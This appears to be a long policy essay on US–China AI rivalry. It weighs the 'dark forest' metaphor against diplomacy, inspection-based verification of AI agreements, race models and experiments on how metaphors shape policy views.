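Each government also judges the other by what it does during the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In the interview where he announced the agreement on human control, Bessent also said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump,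 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

A few days earlier, an editorial in the state-run *China Daily*, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had welcomed dialogue as a way to manage risks. But it said the United States was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China. Bessent answered that the pledge on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, since two countries can compete to sell chatbots while keeping AI from launching missiles. The Chinese leadership may still find it hard to separate the pledge from the competition, because the chips that the United States withholds would serve both commercial and military AI.

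### What each side thinks the other believes

The second level of the chain, in which A doubts what B thinks of A, is harder to resolve with a private message. Suppose Bessent tells He Lifeng in confidence that the United States does not expect a Chinese attack. He Lifeng may believe it, but he cannot be sure that American generals have heard the same assessment. But if Trump and Xi make a pledge together in front of cameras, each government knows that the other has heard it, and knows that the other knows this.

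A public pledge can therefore address several levels of doubt at once, but *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* would weigh that advantage against the risk that, if one side breaks the pledge, the failure is also public. For this reason, the pledge on human control and the incident channel might need different treatment. The leaders can safely repeat the pledge in public, while officials will probably admit an embarrassing accident only if they expect the admission to stay private.

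Trump's public remarks have made this kind of reassurance harder. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

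Roytburg contrasts these statements with what American officials were doing in private. Bessent had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety.

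A reasonable defence of Trump's position is that a government can oppose worldwide regulation and still want a hotline with its main rival. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up while they disagreed about most other things. A hotline proposal may even be more convincing from a government that dislikes rules, because such a government is unlikely to propose one for show.

The contradiction still causes problems, because Chinese officials have to decide which American speaks for the government. If Trump's posts represent the policy, Bessent's channel could disappear after one bad week. Suspicion can then continue even between well-meaning negotiators, since each must wonder what the other's superiors believe. Americans face a similar problem with China's closed-door policymaking, as Lee noted. Xi's calls for safety also serve a campaign to win over developing countries, and Roytburg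 notes that they let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

### Talking in order to spy

Some American supporters of dialogue value it for reasons that could alarm China. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said in July that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow also quotes her asking whether Americans would want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that remark might well order negotiators to reveal nothing.

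In the novels, the Trisolarans learn enough about Cheng Xin to know when to attack. Talks could be dangerous in the same way if one government learned that the other's defences were weak. But much of what a government learns about a rival makes it less afraid. An American negotiator might discover that a feared Chinese project was behind schedule, or that Chinese engineers also worry about losing control of their models. Both countries spy on each other anyway, and talks add a source that each side can at least question face to face.

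Chu's argument may also help to keep the talks going. An American politician who has no interest in reassuring China might still support meetings where the United States learns something useful, and a Chinese politician could reason the same way. This becomes difficult when both delegations want to learn a lot and say little. Chan's idea of starting with public information is one answer, because neither side reveals a secret by discussing an accident that newspapers have already reported.

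James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former negotiator with China, is more doubtful about how far the talks can go. Asked at the October panel whether arms control was a suitable model for AI, he replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He suggested working instead on standards, principles and guidelines, which the two governments could discuss before either could check whether the other was following them.

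## Can verification do what talk cannot?

A government that is secretly racing can make the same promises as one that is holding back, but it would find it harder to pass an inspection. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping to an agreement, through inspection, monitoring or technical means. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, warns that countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same.

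### What a clean inspection is worth

In the worked example, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is at most one in three. If A puts that chance at 40% because it suspects that B is racing in secret despite promising restraint, A will race.

Now suppose that inspectors visit B, and that they catch 80 per cent of cheats and never accuse an honest state. They could find nothing for two reasons. B may be honest, which has a probability of 0.6, or it may be cheating and escape detection, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. After a clean result, the chance that B is cheating is

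0.08 / (0.08 + 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.68,

or about 0.12. Restraint is then worth about 3.5 points to A and racing about 2.9, so A holds back.

Inspectors could be much worse and still be adequate. If they caught only a quarter of cheats, a clean result would lower A's doubt to exactly one in three, which is just low enough. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, he said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" and that the treaty's checks would get the job done.

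A more suspicious government needs better inspectors. If A began 80 per cent sure that B was cheating, inspectors would have to catch about 88 per cent of cheats for a clean result to change A's mind. If A were completely certain that B was cheating, it would learn nothing from any inspection that could miss a cheat.

Inspections can also change what B does. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that if monitoring would expose cheating at once, neither side needs to trust the other, and it doesn't matter whether either has aggressive aims. In a simplified form of their condition, a state has no reason to cheat when

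[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a single round of cheating produces the forbidden capability, and *τ* is the chance that inspectors notice a failed round. *S* is what the state loses if the deal collapses, and *G* is what it gains from the new capability. Suppose *G* is four times *S*. If *λ* is 0.1, inspectors must notice at least a third of failed rounds. If *λ* is 0.2, they must notice at least three-quarters.

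Inspectors have to be better when cheating can succeed quickly, so AI, which develops fast, is harder to control than shipbuilding. More frequent inspections help because they leave less time to cheat between visits.

### False alarms

Real inspectors sometimes accuse honest states. If they still catch 80 per cent of cheats but also flag one honest state in five, a clean result remains reassuring, since it leaves a 0.14 chance that B is cheating. The probability of a correct alarm is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, and that of a false alarm is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. After an alarm, the chance that B is cheating is therefore 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and A races. More than a quarter of these alarms are false, so verification would sometimes lead A to race when B is honest.

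Coe and Vaynman also note that if honest states often get punished anyway, they have less reason to stay honest, and the deal becomes harder to sustain.

A sensible government would check again before acting on an ambiguous finding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the inspecting side could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, and demand more intrusive checks before calling for a pause in computing or imposing partial penalties.

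In the example, one clean follow-up inspection brings the chance that B is cheating back to 0.4, where it started. A second brings it down to 0.14. This assumes that the inspections' errors are independent, which would not be true if the same faulty instrument caused the alarm every time. It also assumes that A will wait for two more inspections while it thinks B is probably cheating.

### A result that both sides know about

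A clean report on B settles A's doubts about B, but A must also consider B's doubts about A. Suppose each state inspects the other, with the error rates above, and A has kept its word. A's inspectors have found nothing, so A puts the chance that B is cheating at 0.14. But there is a one-in-five chance that B's inspectors have wrongly flagged A, in which case an honest B would race out of fear. The total chance that B will race is

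0.14 + 0.86 × 0.2,

or about 0.31, which is barely within the limit. If the inspectors wrongly flagged one honest state in four instead of one in five, it would be 0.36. A would then race, even though its own inspectors had found nothing and B might have a clean report on A in its files.

If B shows A that report, this second danger disappears. B also needs to know that A has received it, or B will worry that A is still worried. The simplest solution is for one inspection body to give both governments the same findings at the same meeting. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides always see the result of monitoring. This assumption matters because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model a single hidden misreading could start a permanent race.

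### What there is to check in AI

An AI agreement might limit how large a model anyone may train, or require certain safety tests before a company releases one. Baker and colleagues consider how to verify rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide the job into four parts:

1. Check that the declared work on the chips is the work the chips did.
2. Check that this work follows the rules.
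3. Check that known data centres are doing no undeclared work.
4. Check that there are no hidden data centres.

A cheat will choose whichever of these parts the inspectors check least well. If they would catch 90 per cent of violations in three parts but only 20 per cent in the fourth, a cheat who uses the fourth faces a 20 per cent risk of being caught. In the worked example, that risk is too low for a clean result to reassure A.

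**Counting chips** could show how many a country has and where they are. This is easier than it sounds because only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and could stop production if tracking failed.

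Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large facilities only, and located those housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Inspectors with legal powers would find more, but smaller sites leave fewer traces. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

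*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates site visits as an established but invasive way to check a chip's location. A newer method needs no visit because it estimates the location from the time the chip takes to exchange signals with trusted servers. The paper suggests testing such methods first on exported chips, where they would be useful straight away, and later using them for international agreements.

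**Monitoring data centres** could show what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use, so that inspectors can compare the records with what the company declared. Engineers could add some of these devices to chips already in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, with a concentrated effort, engineers might design, build and deploy such equipment in as little as several months. But nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install everywhere, and each country would have to satisfy itself that the other wasn't using the devices to spy on it.

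**On-chip mechanisms** could give the most detailed view, because the chip would keep a record of its work. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data while neither sees the other's. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests this way with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions. New features would take years to reach a large share of the world's chips, and a government can't confirm what is inside a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would have particular reason to worry that an American chip could transmit information about its owner's activity.

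**Inspections** could confirm what the instruments indicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as usable now, and they have the best precedents, above all those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. But they take a lot of labour and show a site's condition only at the time of the visit. The most demanding AI audits, with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception, aren't yet feasible.

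**Whistleblowers** could reveal things that no instrument measures, such as a secret project or an order to falsify a record. A reporting channel needs no new technology, so Baker and colleagues count it among the options closest to ready. How well it works depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. An engineer in either country who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project might well go to prison, so an agreement would have to protect such people from their own governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including some anonymous ones. It also warns that research is harder to detect than large data centres because it needs relatively few chips. Arnold raised the same difficulty about better algorithms.

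Several weak verification methods can be effective in combination. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: on-chip features, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence services. If each layer independently caught a quarter of cheats, the six together would catch about 82 per cent. But false alarms would accumulate too. If each layer independently flagged an honest state 5 per cent of the time, more than a quarter of honest states would set off at least one alarm. An agreement with many layers therefore needs clear rules about how much weight to give an alarm from a single layer.

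### How soon could it work?

Harack and colleagues assess states' ability to verify different kinds of AI agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
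| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Trump and Xi's pledge in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions belongs near the bottom of this table, because armies don't let rivals examine their weapons software and weapons can move. The commitment the two governments have so far found easiest to make is among the hardest to check. An agreement on how companies train and test large models in data centres would be easier to verify but would affect the commercial race more directly.

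Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Harack and colleagues. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers, so verification would rely heavily on personnel. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should rest mainly on personnel. Chips will probably still matter in five years, but the same number of them will do more.

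For that reason, Baker and colleagues don't think verification could keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely. They see its purpose as ensuring that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This would give a frightened government time to do something other than race.

### What inspectors might give away

In Liu's forest, a civilization could not prove its peaceful intentions without giving away its position. Coe and Vaynman find a milder version of this problem throughout the history of arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state isn't cheating, but if it reveals too much about the state's defences, the other side may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. No agreement is possible when one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely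 allow.

Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so a thorough inspection would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

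Governments usually presume that a state refusing inspection is cheating. That presumption was wrong about Iraq, and it fed the chain of suspicion. The Americans misjudged Saddam partly because they didn't see how their efforts to remove him looked to him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They couldn't agree to limit armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly supplied its forces were. In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized they couldn't accept the same inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used a sensor at a missile factory to recognize banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

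AI data centres are large and hard to hide, like the warships, but like the aircraft they have both civilian and military uses, and the same building can serve a chatbot company or an army. A list of their locations would help a government planning sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Washington and Beijing already know where many of each other's largest data centres are, so a declaration would reveal less than it would in Liu's forest.

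The contents of a data centre are more sensitive than its address. Inspecting a model is riskier than inspecting a Soviet missile was, because an inspector could copy the model's weights and take it away. Under a good agreement, the parties would therefore share the less sensitive information openly and protect the rest by technical means. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend, so that inspectors would be less likely to see other secrets.

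Coe and Vaynman also suggest leaving the inspections to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both states would have to believe that this body was impartial and that the other side hadn't infiltrated it, and after Iraq they might not.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Even perfectly secure information might be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it down by the same amount. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

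Take two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *μ* at 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as cutting every corner. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance is zero.
- If each team knows only its own skill, the chance is 33 per cent.
- If both teams know both levels of skill, the chance is 42 per cent.

When each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Making skill public can increase the danger, because any two closely matched teams will then cut corners, however good they are. But it can also reduce the danger. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent when skill is private and 42 per cent when it is public.

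*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. The state that performs better usually wins, and a number called decisiveness determines how often. The paper finds that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In its main example, where skill ranges from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is strong, public knowledge becomes riskier once a lead of half a point would win about 95 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces risk because a state that learns it is far behind often stops trying to catch up.

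Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples in which accurate information could prevent a race or provoke one. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans couldn't check this, believed they were far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the United States learned from the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 that it had a close rival, which spurred it into a space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

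The United States and China are close rivals. So if a small lead could decide their race, each might cut back on safety after learning exactly how close they are. But if software leads are as brief as Graylin expects, the race is less decisive and openness should do more good than harm.

### Proving compliance without revealing strength

Information about capability makes these races worse, but verification is mainly supposed to provide information about compliance. In both models, a team may know how skilled its rival is, but it can't check the rival's safety level or agree with the rival to take precautions.

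Suppose the two enemies in the first example could make a verifiable agreement to take every precaution. The more skilled team would still win, but the chance of disaster would fall to zero. Before learning who was ahead, each team could expect an average payoff of 0.5, up from 0.29 when skill is public and there is no agreement, so both would want to sign. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements when they are needed.

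It might be possible to check compliance while hiding most of what it reveals about capability. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides build and guard together and that neither can use to read the other's data. It would work roughly as follows:

1. While a company trains a model, monitoring equipment produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short string of characters that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
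2. The company later sends the data, in encrypted form, to the shared data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, so the company can't substitute a more innocent version.
4. They run the inspecting side's tests, which the company can't see and so can't prepare for.
5. Only a small result comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

A Chinese inspector would learn that an American model had passed a required test, but not how the company built it. Nobody has yet produced a detailed plan for a shared data centre that both governments would trust with their most valuable secrets.

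Checking compliance also reveals something about capability. If a rule limits how much computing power a company may use, a rival that learns the company passed also learns the most it could have used. From a count of chips, a rival can estimate roughly how much a country could train, even if every chip is used within the rules. The trailing country might respond by working harder, and the leader might discover that its lead was smaller than it thought. Negotiators could reduce this problem by regulating safety practices instead of computing power, for example by requiring tests of every large model for the ability to help make biological weapons. But those rules are harder to write, and passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

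When rivals cannot avoid knowing something about each other's capabilities, the leader might reward the follower for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but if the rewards for coming first are high, it prevents a race only when the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes. China would also find such a pact hard to accept, because it would have to give up the technology in which it has nearly caught up.

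## Does the metaphor encourage fatalism?

Governments will pay for hotlines and inspections only if they think suspicion can be reduced. Liu's story can be used to argue either way.

On a fatalist reading, the two countries' situation makes them distrust each other, and a government that tries to cooperate is naive. Lee's claim that the distrust is built into the two political systems fits this reading, as do the views of the techno-nationalist readers Zhang describes. On a diagnostic reading, the hunters shoot because they don't know each other's intentions, so anyone who can supply that knowledge can prevent some of the shooting.

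### The case for each reading

A person can be a fatalist about the AI rivalry without believing that Chinese or American leaders are wicked, because intentions can change much faster than computing power. An American president might be rightly convinced that Xi means no harm and still worry about Xi's successor, and Chinese leaders have seen American chip rules change from one administration to the next. Inspections don't solve this problem, because a country that has honestly kept an agreement for five years still has its chips and engineers if a new leader decides to withdraw.

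According to He and Heeks in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, neorealists tend to see the turn towards great-power competition as the inevitable result of a shift in the balance of power. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, 74 per cent of Americans polled did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI.

A government can distrust a rival permanently and still gain from an agreement with it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each assumed that the other would cheat if it could, which is why they argued so much about inspections. The fatalist must also show that no agreement could be checked well enough to be worth having.

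The best support for the diagnostic reading comes from people who accept most of the fatalist's premises. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These are the usual reasons for racing, but the paper argues that they also make a race extremely dangerous, because it could start a war between great powers, produce an AI that nobody controls, or undermine liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody races, provided it can trust the other side not to. The paper calls this a "trust dilemma".

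Graylin reaches a similar view through Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters need one another, unlike Liu's. Graylin adds that the stag hunters have to talk before they enter the forest.

The diagnostic reading also has a weakness, because better knowledge might confirm a country's fears. If inspectors visited a secret data centre and found that a rival was racing, the race would continue even though the diagnosis had been correct.

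Much of the disagreement is about how likely the rival is to be a committed racer. In the worked example, reassurance can work only if that probability is below one-third. A fatalist should be able to say what evidence supports a higher probability and whether inspections could lower it.

### How the metaphor could fulfil itself

A leader who doesn't believe in the dark forest may still act on it if they think the other side believes in it.

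In the worked example, A puts the chance that B is a committed racer at 0.2. If A also puts the chance that a peaceful B has accepted Luo Ji's logic and will race because of it at 0.1, the total chance that B will race is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, and A still holds back.

Now suppose that, if B has not accepted the theory, there is a 10 per cent chance that B thinks A has, and will race to protect itself. The chance that a peaceful B races becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. The total rises to

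0.2 + 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.352,

which is just over the threshold, so A races. It could be that neither government believes a word of the theory.

Ferguson's 2020 column could have contributed slightly to this process, since a Chinese official who read it would have learned that a prominent American expected China to think in dark-forest terms. Nobody has shown that the column influenced any official in either country.

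There is a little more evidence about the language of an AI race. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it suggests a plausible way for the prophecy to come true. American talk of dominance would weaken the Chinese officials and researchers who favour caution, and China would then look more like the rival that Americans had described.

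Su and Jia warn that a public frightened by a bad analogy may punish leaders who back down, pushing leaders towards a more aggressive foreign policy. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the Bennett School of Public Policy's introduction to a collection of essays from Cambridge, argues that the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

Fear can also encourage cooperation, as when the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, reports a small test of this. The experimenter recruited 42 people from a LessWrong chat channel and asked about half of them to imagine being the US president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself and will soon control the country's military, and advisers recommend an immediate strike. Of those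 who read it, 38 per cent authorized the strike.

Everyone then estimated the chances of cooperation over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario put the chance of mutual AI lab inspections at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the other group, and the chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19 per cent, compared with 13. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* calls this a pilot, and the sample is too small and unusual to settle anything. The estimates also measure whether participants expected governments to cooperate, not whether they wanted them to. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that dark stories always make people give up on agreements.

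### Beasts and viruses

Psychologists have tested whether metaphors can change people's views of policy, mostly with stories about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 American students a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. All the students saw the same crime figures, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, while the others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood.

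The students then wrote what Addison should do. Among those who had read about a beast, 74 per cent favoured enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read about a virus. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

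The two psychologists ran four more experiments online:

- With only one word changed ("beast" or "virus"), 71 per cent of the beast group and 54 per cent of the virus group favoured enforcement.
- When participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor, the two groups' answers were almost the same.
- When participants chose which issue to investigate further, 40 per cent of the beast group and 22 per cent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons.
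- When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, it had no effect on what they chose to investigate.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If they are right, describing Chinese AI as a threat in a dark forest might change how officials new to the subject interpret later intelligence reports, but hardly affect officials who have already read such reports for years.

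In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the main result. The original study had no neutral version for comparison, so they added one in which crime was simply a "problem". They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could fit either a beast or a virus. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's views both before and after reading.

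The researchers found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small one, so they made the fourth much larger.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, found the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), even when people chose from a list of policies. Their *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since the earlier work but that metaphors still had an influence. Together, the studies suggest that one metaphor in a short text has at most a modest effect, which depends on details of the wording.

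The dark forest could have a stronger or weaker effect than a one-word metaphor. Everybody knows what to do about a wild beast, but only people who know Liu's story will connect a dark forest with shooting first. To others it may just sound dangerous. People who know the story have often spent many hours with it, and it comes with an argument, so it might influence them far more than a single word would, though the crime experiments can't show how much.

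### Experiments on the AI race

No published experiment appears to have tested the dark forest metaphor. The closest study tested messages about an AI race and is reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, before any of today's leading models existed. Researchers gave Americans one of three short news articles or none. One quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk saying that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

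Only the Musk article made much difference. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27 per cent. The nationalist article had little effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that people easily become more hawkish when they hear talk of beating China.

But everyone in the study, including those who saw no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The study therefore can't show the effect of the word "race" by itself, because the word might have affected everyone equally before the comparison started.

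The advocacy group's poll found a change in the other direction. The share of respondents who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as fast as possible rose to 33 per cent after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The poll had no comparison group, so the change could have come from thinking about China, from hearing the question twice, or from the pollsters' wording.

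A better test could borrow the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people answer questions, read a packet of articles in one of several wordings, and answer again. One group could read articles describing US–China rivalry as a dark forest, another as a stag hunt, and a third in plain language. Researchers would then ask whether inspections are worth attempting and how likely the other country is to race. Running the test in both countries would show whether readers of Liu respond differently from people who have only heard the phrase "dark forest".

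Surveys suggest that years of race talk have not made most people fatalists. In GovAI's survey, Americans tended to agree weakly both with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly accepts the White House's picture of a race. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

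Opinion also differs by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans but 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the AI leader.

There are signs of the same willingness in China. *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?* reports that 60.7 per cent of the students surveyed believed AI would not be developed safely unless the two countries cooperated. In an experiment covering seven countries, including China and the United States, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI. However, ordinary citizens don't set arms control policy, and a small group of fatalists in either government could influence it more than public opinion does.

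### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misrepresents China but could still come true because people act on it. A Transformer article based largely on a paper he co-wrote points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, focuses on using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI. The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

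The article also discusses who gains from the story. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

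Xiao, of Tsinghua University, worries about how race language affects officials. If they think one side's gain is the other's loss, they may interpret even a precaution as an attack, and anyone who proposes cooperation may seem to be giving away an advantage. Xiao wants the two governments to manage AI's dangers separately from their competition over its abilities, starting with small steps such as joint exercises in which an AI failure looks like an attack.

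Her objection applies more strongly to the dark forest, because Luo Ji's hunters, unlike runners, can't agree on rules, accept a referee or compete again next year. A government that came to see the rivalry as a dark forest instead of a race would have even less reason to negotiate.

People who call the rivalry a race reply that the contest is real. He and Heeks, who reviewed 62 academic publications and major policy documents, found a serious case for treating AI as a security issue. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is hard to keep within borders, and the US and Chinese militaries are both investing in AI. The Chinese military, for example, is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Some of the critics in their review accept that parts of the race narrative rest on genuine security concerns.

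Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. That rule makes sense if China's speed doesn't depend on theirs, but if China would also slow down under a credible agreement, both could slow down more than the rule allows.

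Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, since different countries could have the best model, the best drones and the most robots. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act, which could provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

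Chinese models are close to American ones and Washington is trying hard to keep its lead, so calling the whole race a fiction goes too far. The criticism is much stronger against the claim that both governments are racing towards a single finish line. That claim could still become true if enough people act on it, so the Chinese plans that Transformer cites need rechecking as policy changes.

### Testing the analogy

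Su and Jia offer a way to decide how much of a metaphor to keep. They write that surface resemblance isn't enough for a sound analogy, which depends on a shared deep structure where the same causes produce the same effects.

The dark forest only partly passes their test. Fear can spread through the security dilemma both in the forest and between the United States and China. But contact is deadly only for hunters who are still hidden, and Washington and Beijing already know about each other, so a phone call between them carries no such danger. The metaphor can help explain why two peaceful governments might race, but it doesn't give them a good reason to stop talking.

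Su and Jia point out that people sometimes choose an analogy to support a policy they already want. They accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to rally domestic support for a harder line on China. If writers choose the dark forest for similar reasons, the metaphor may be more a symptom of fatalism than a cause, and refuting it would change few minds.

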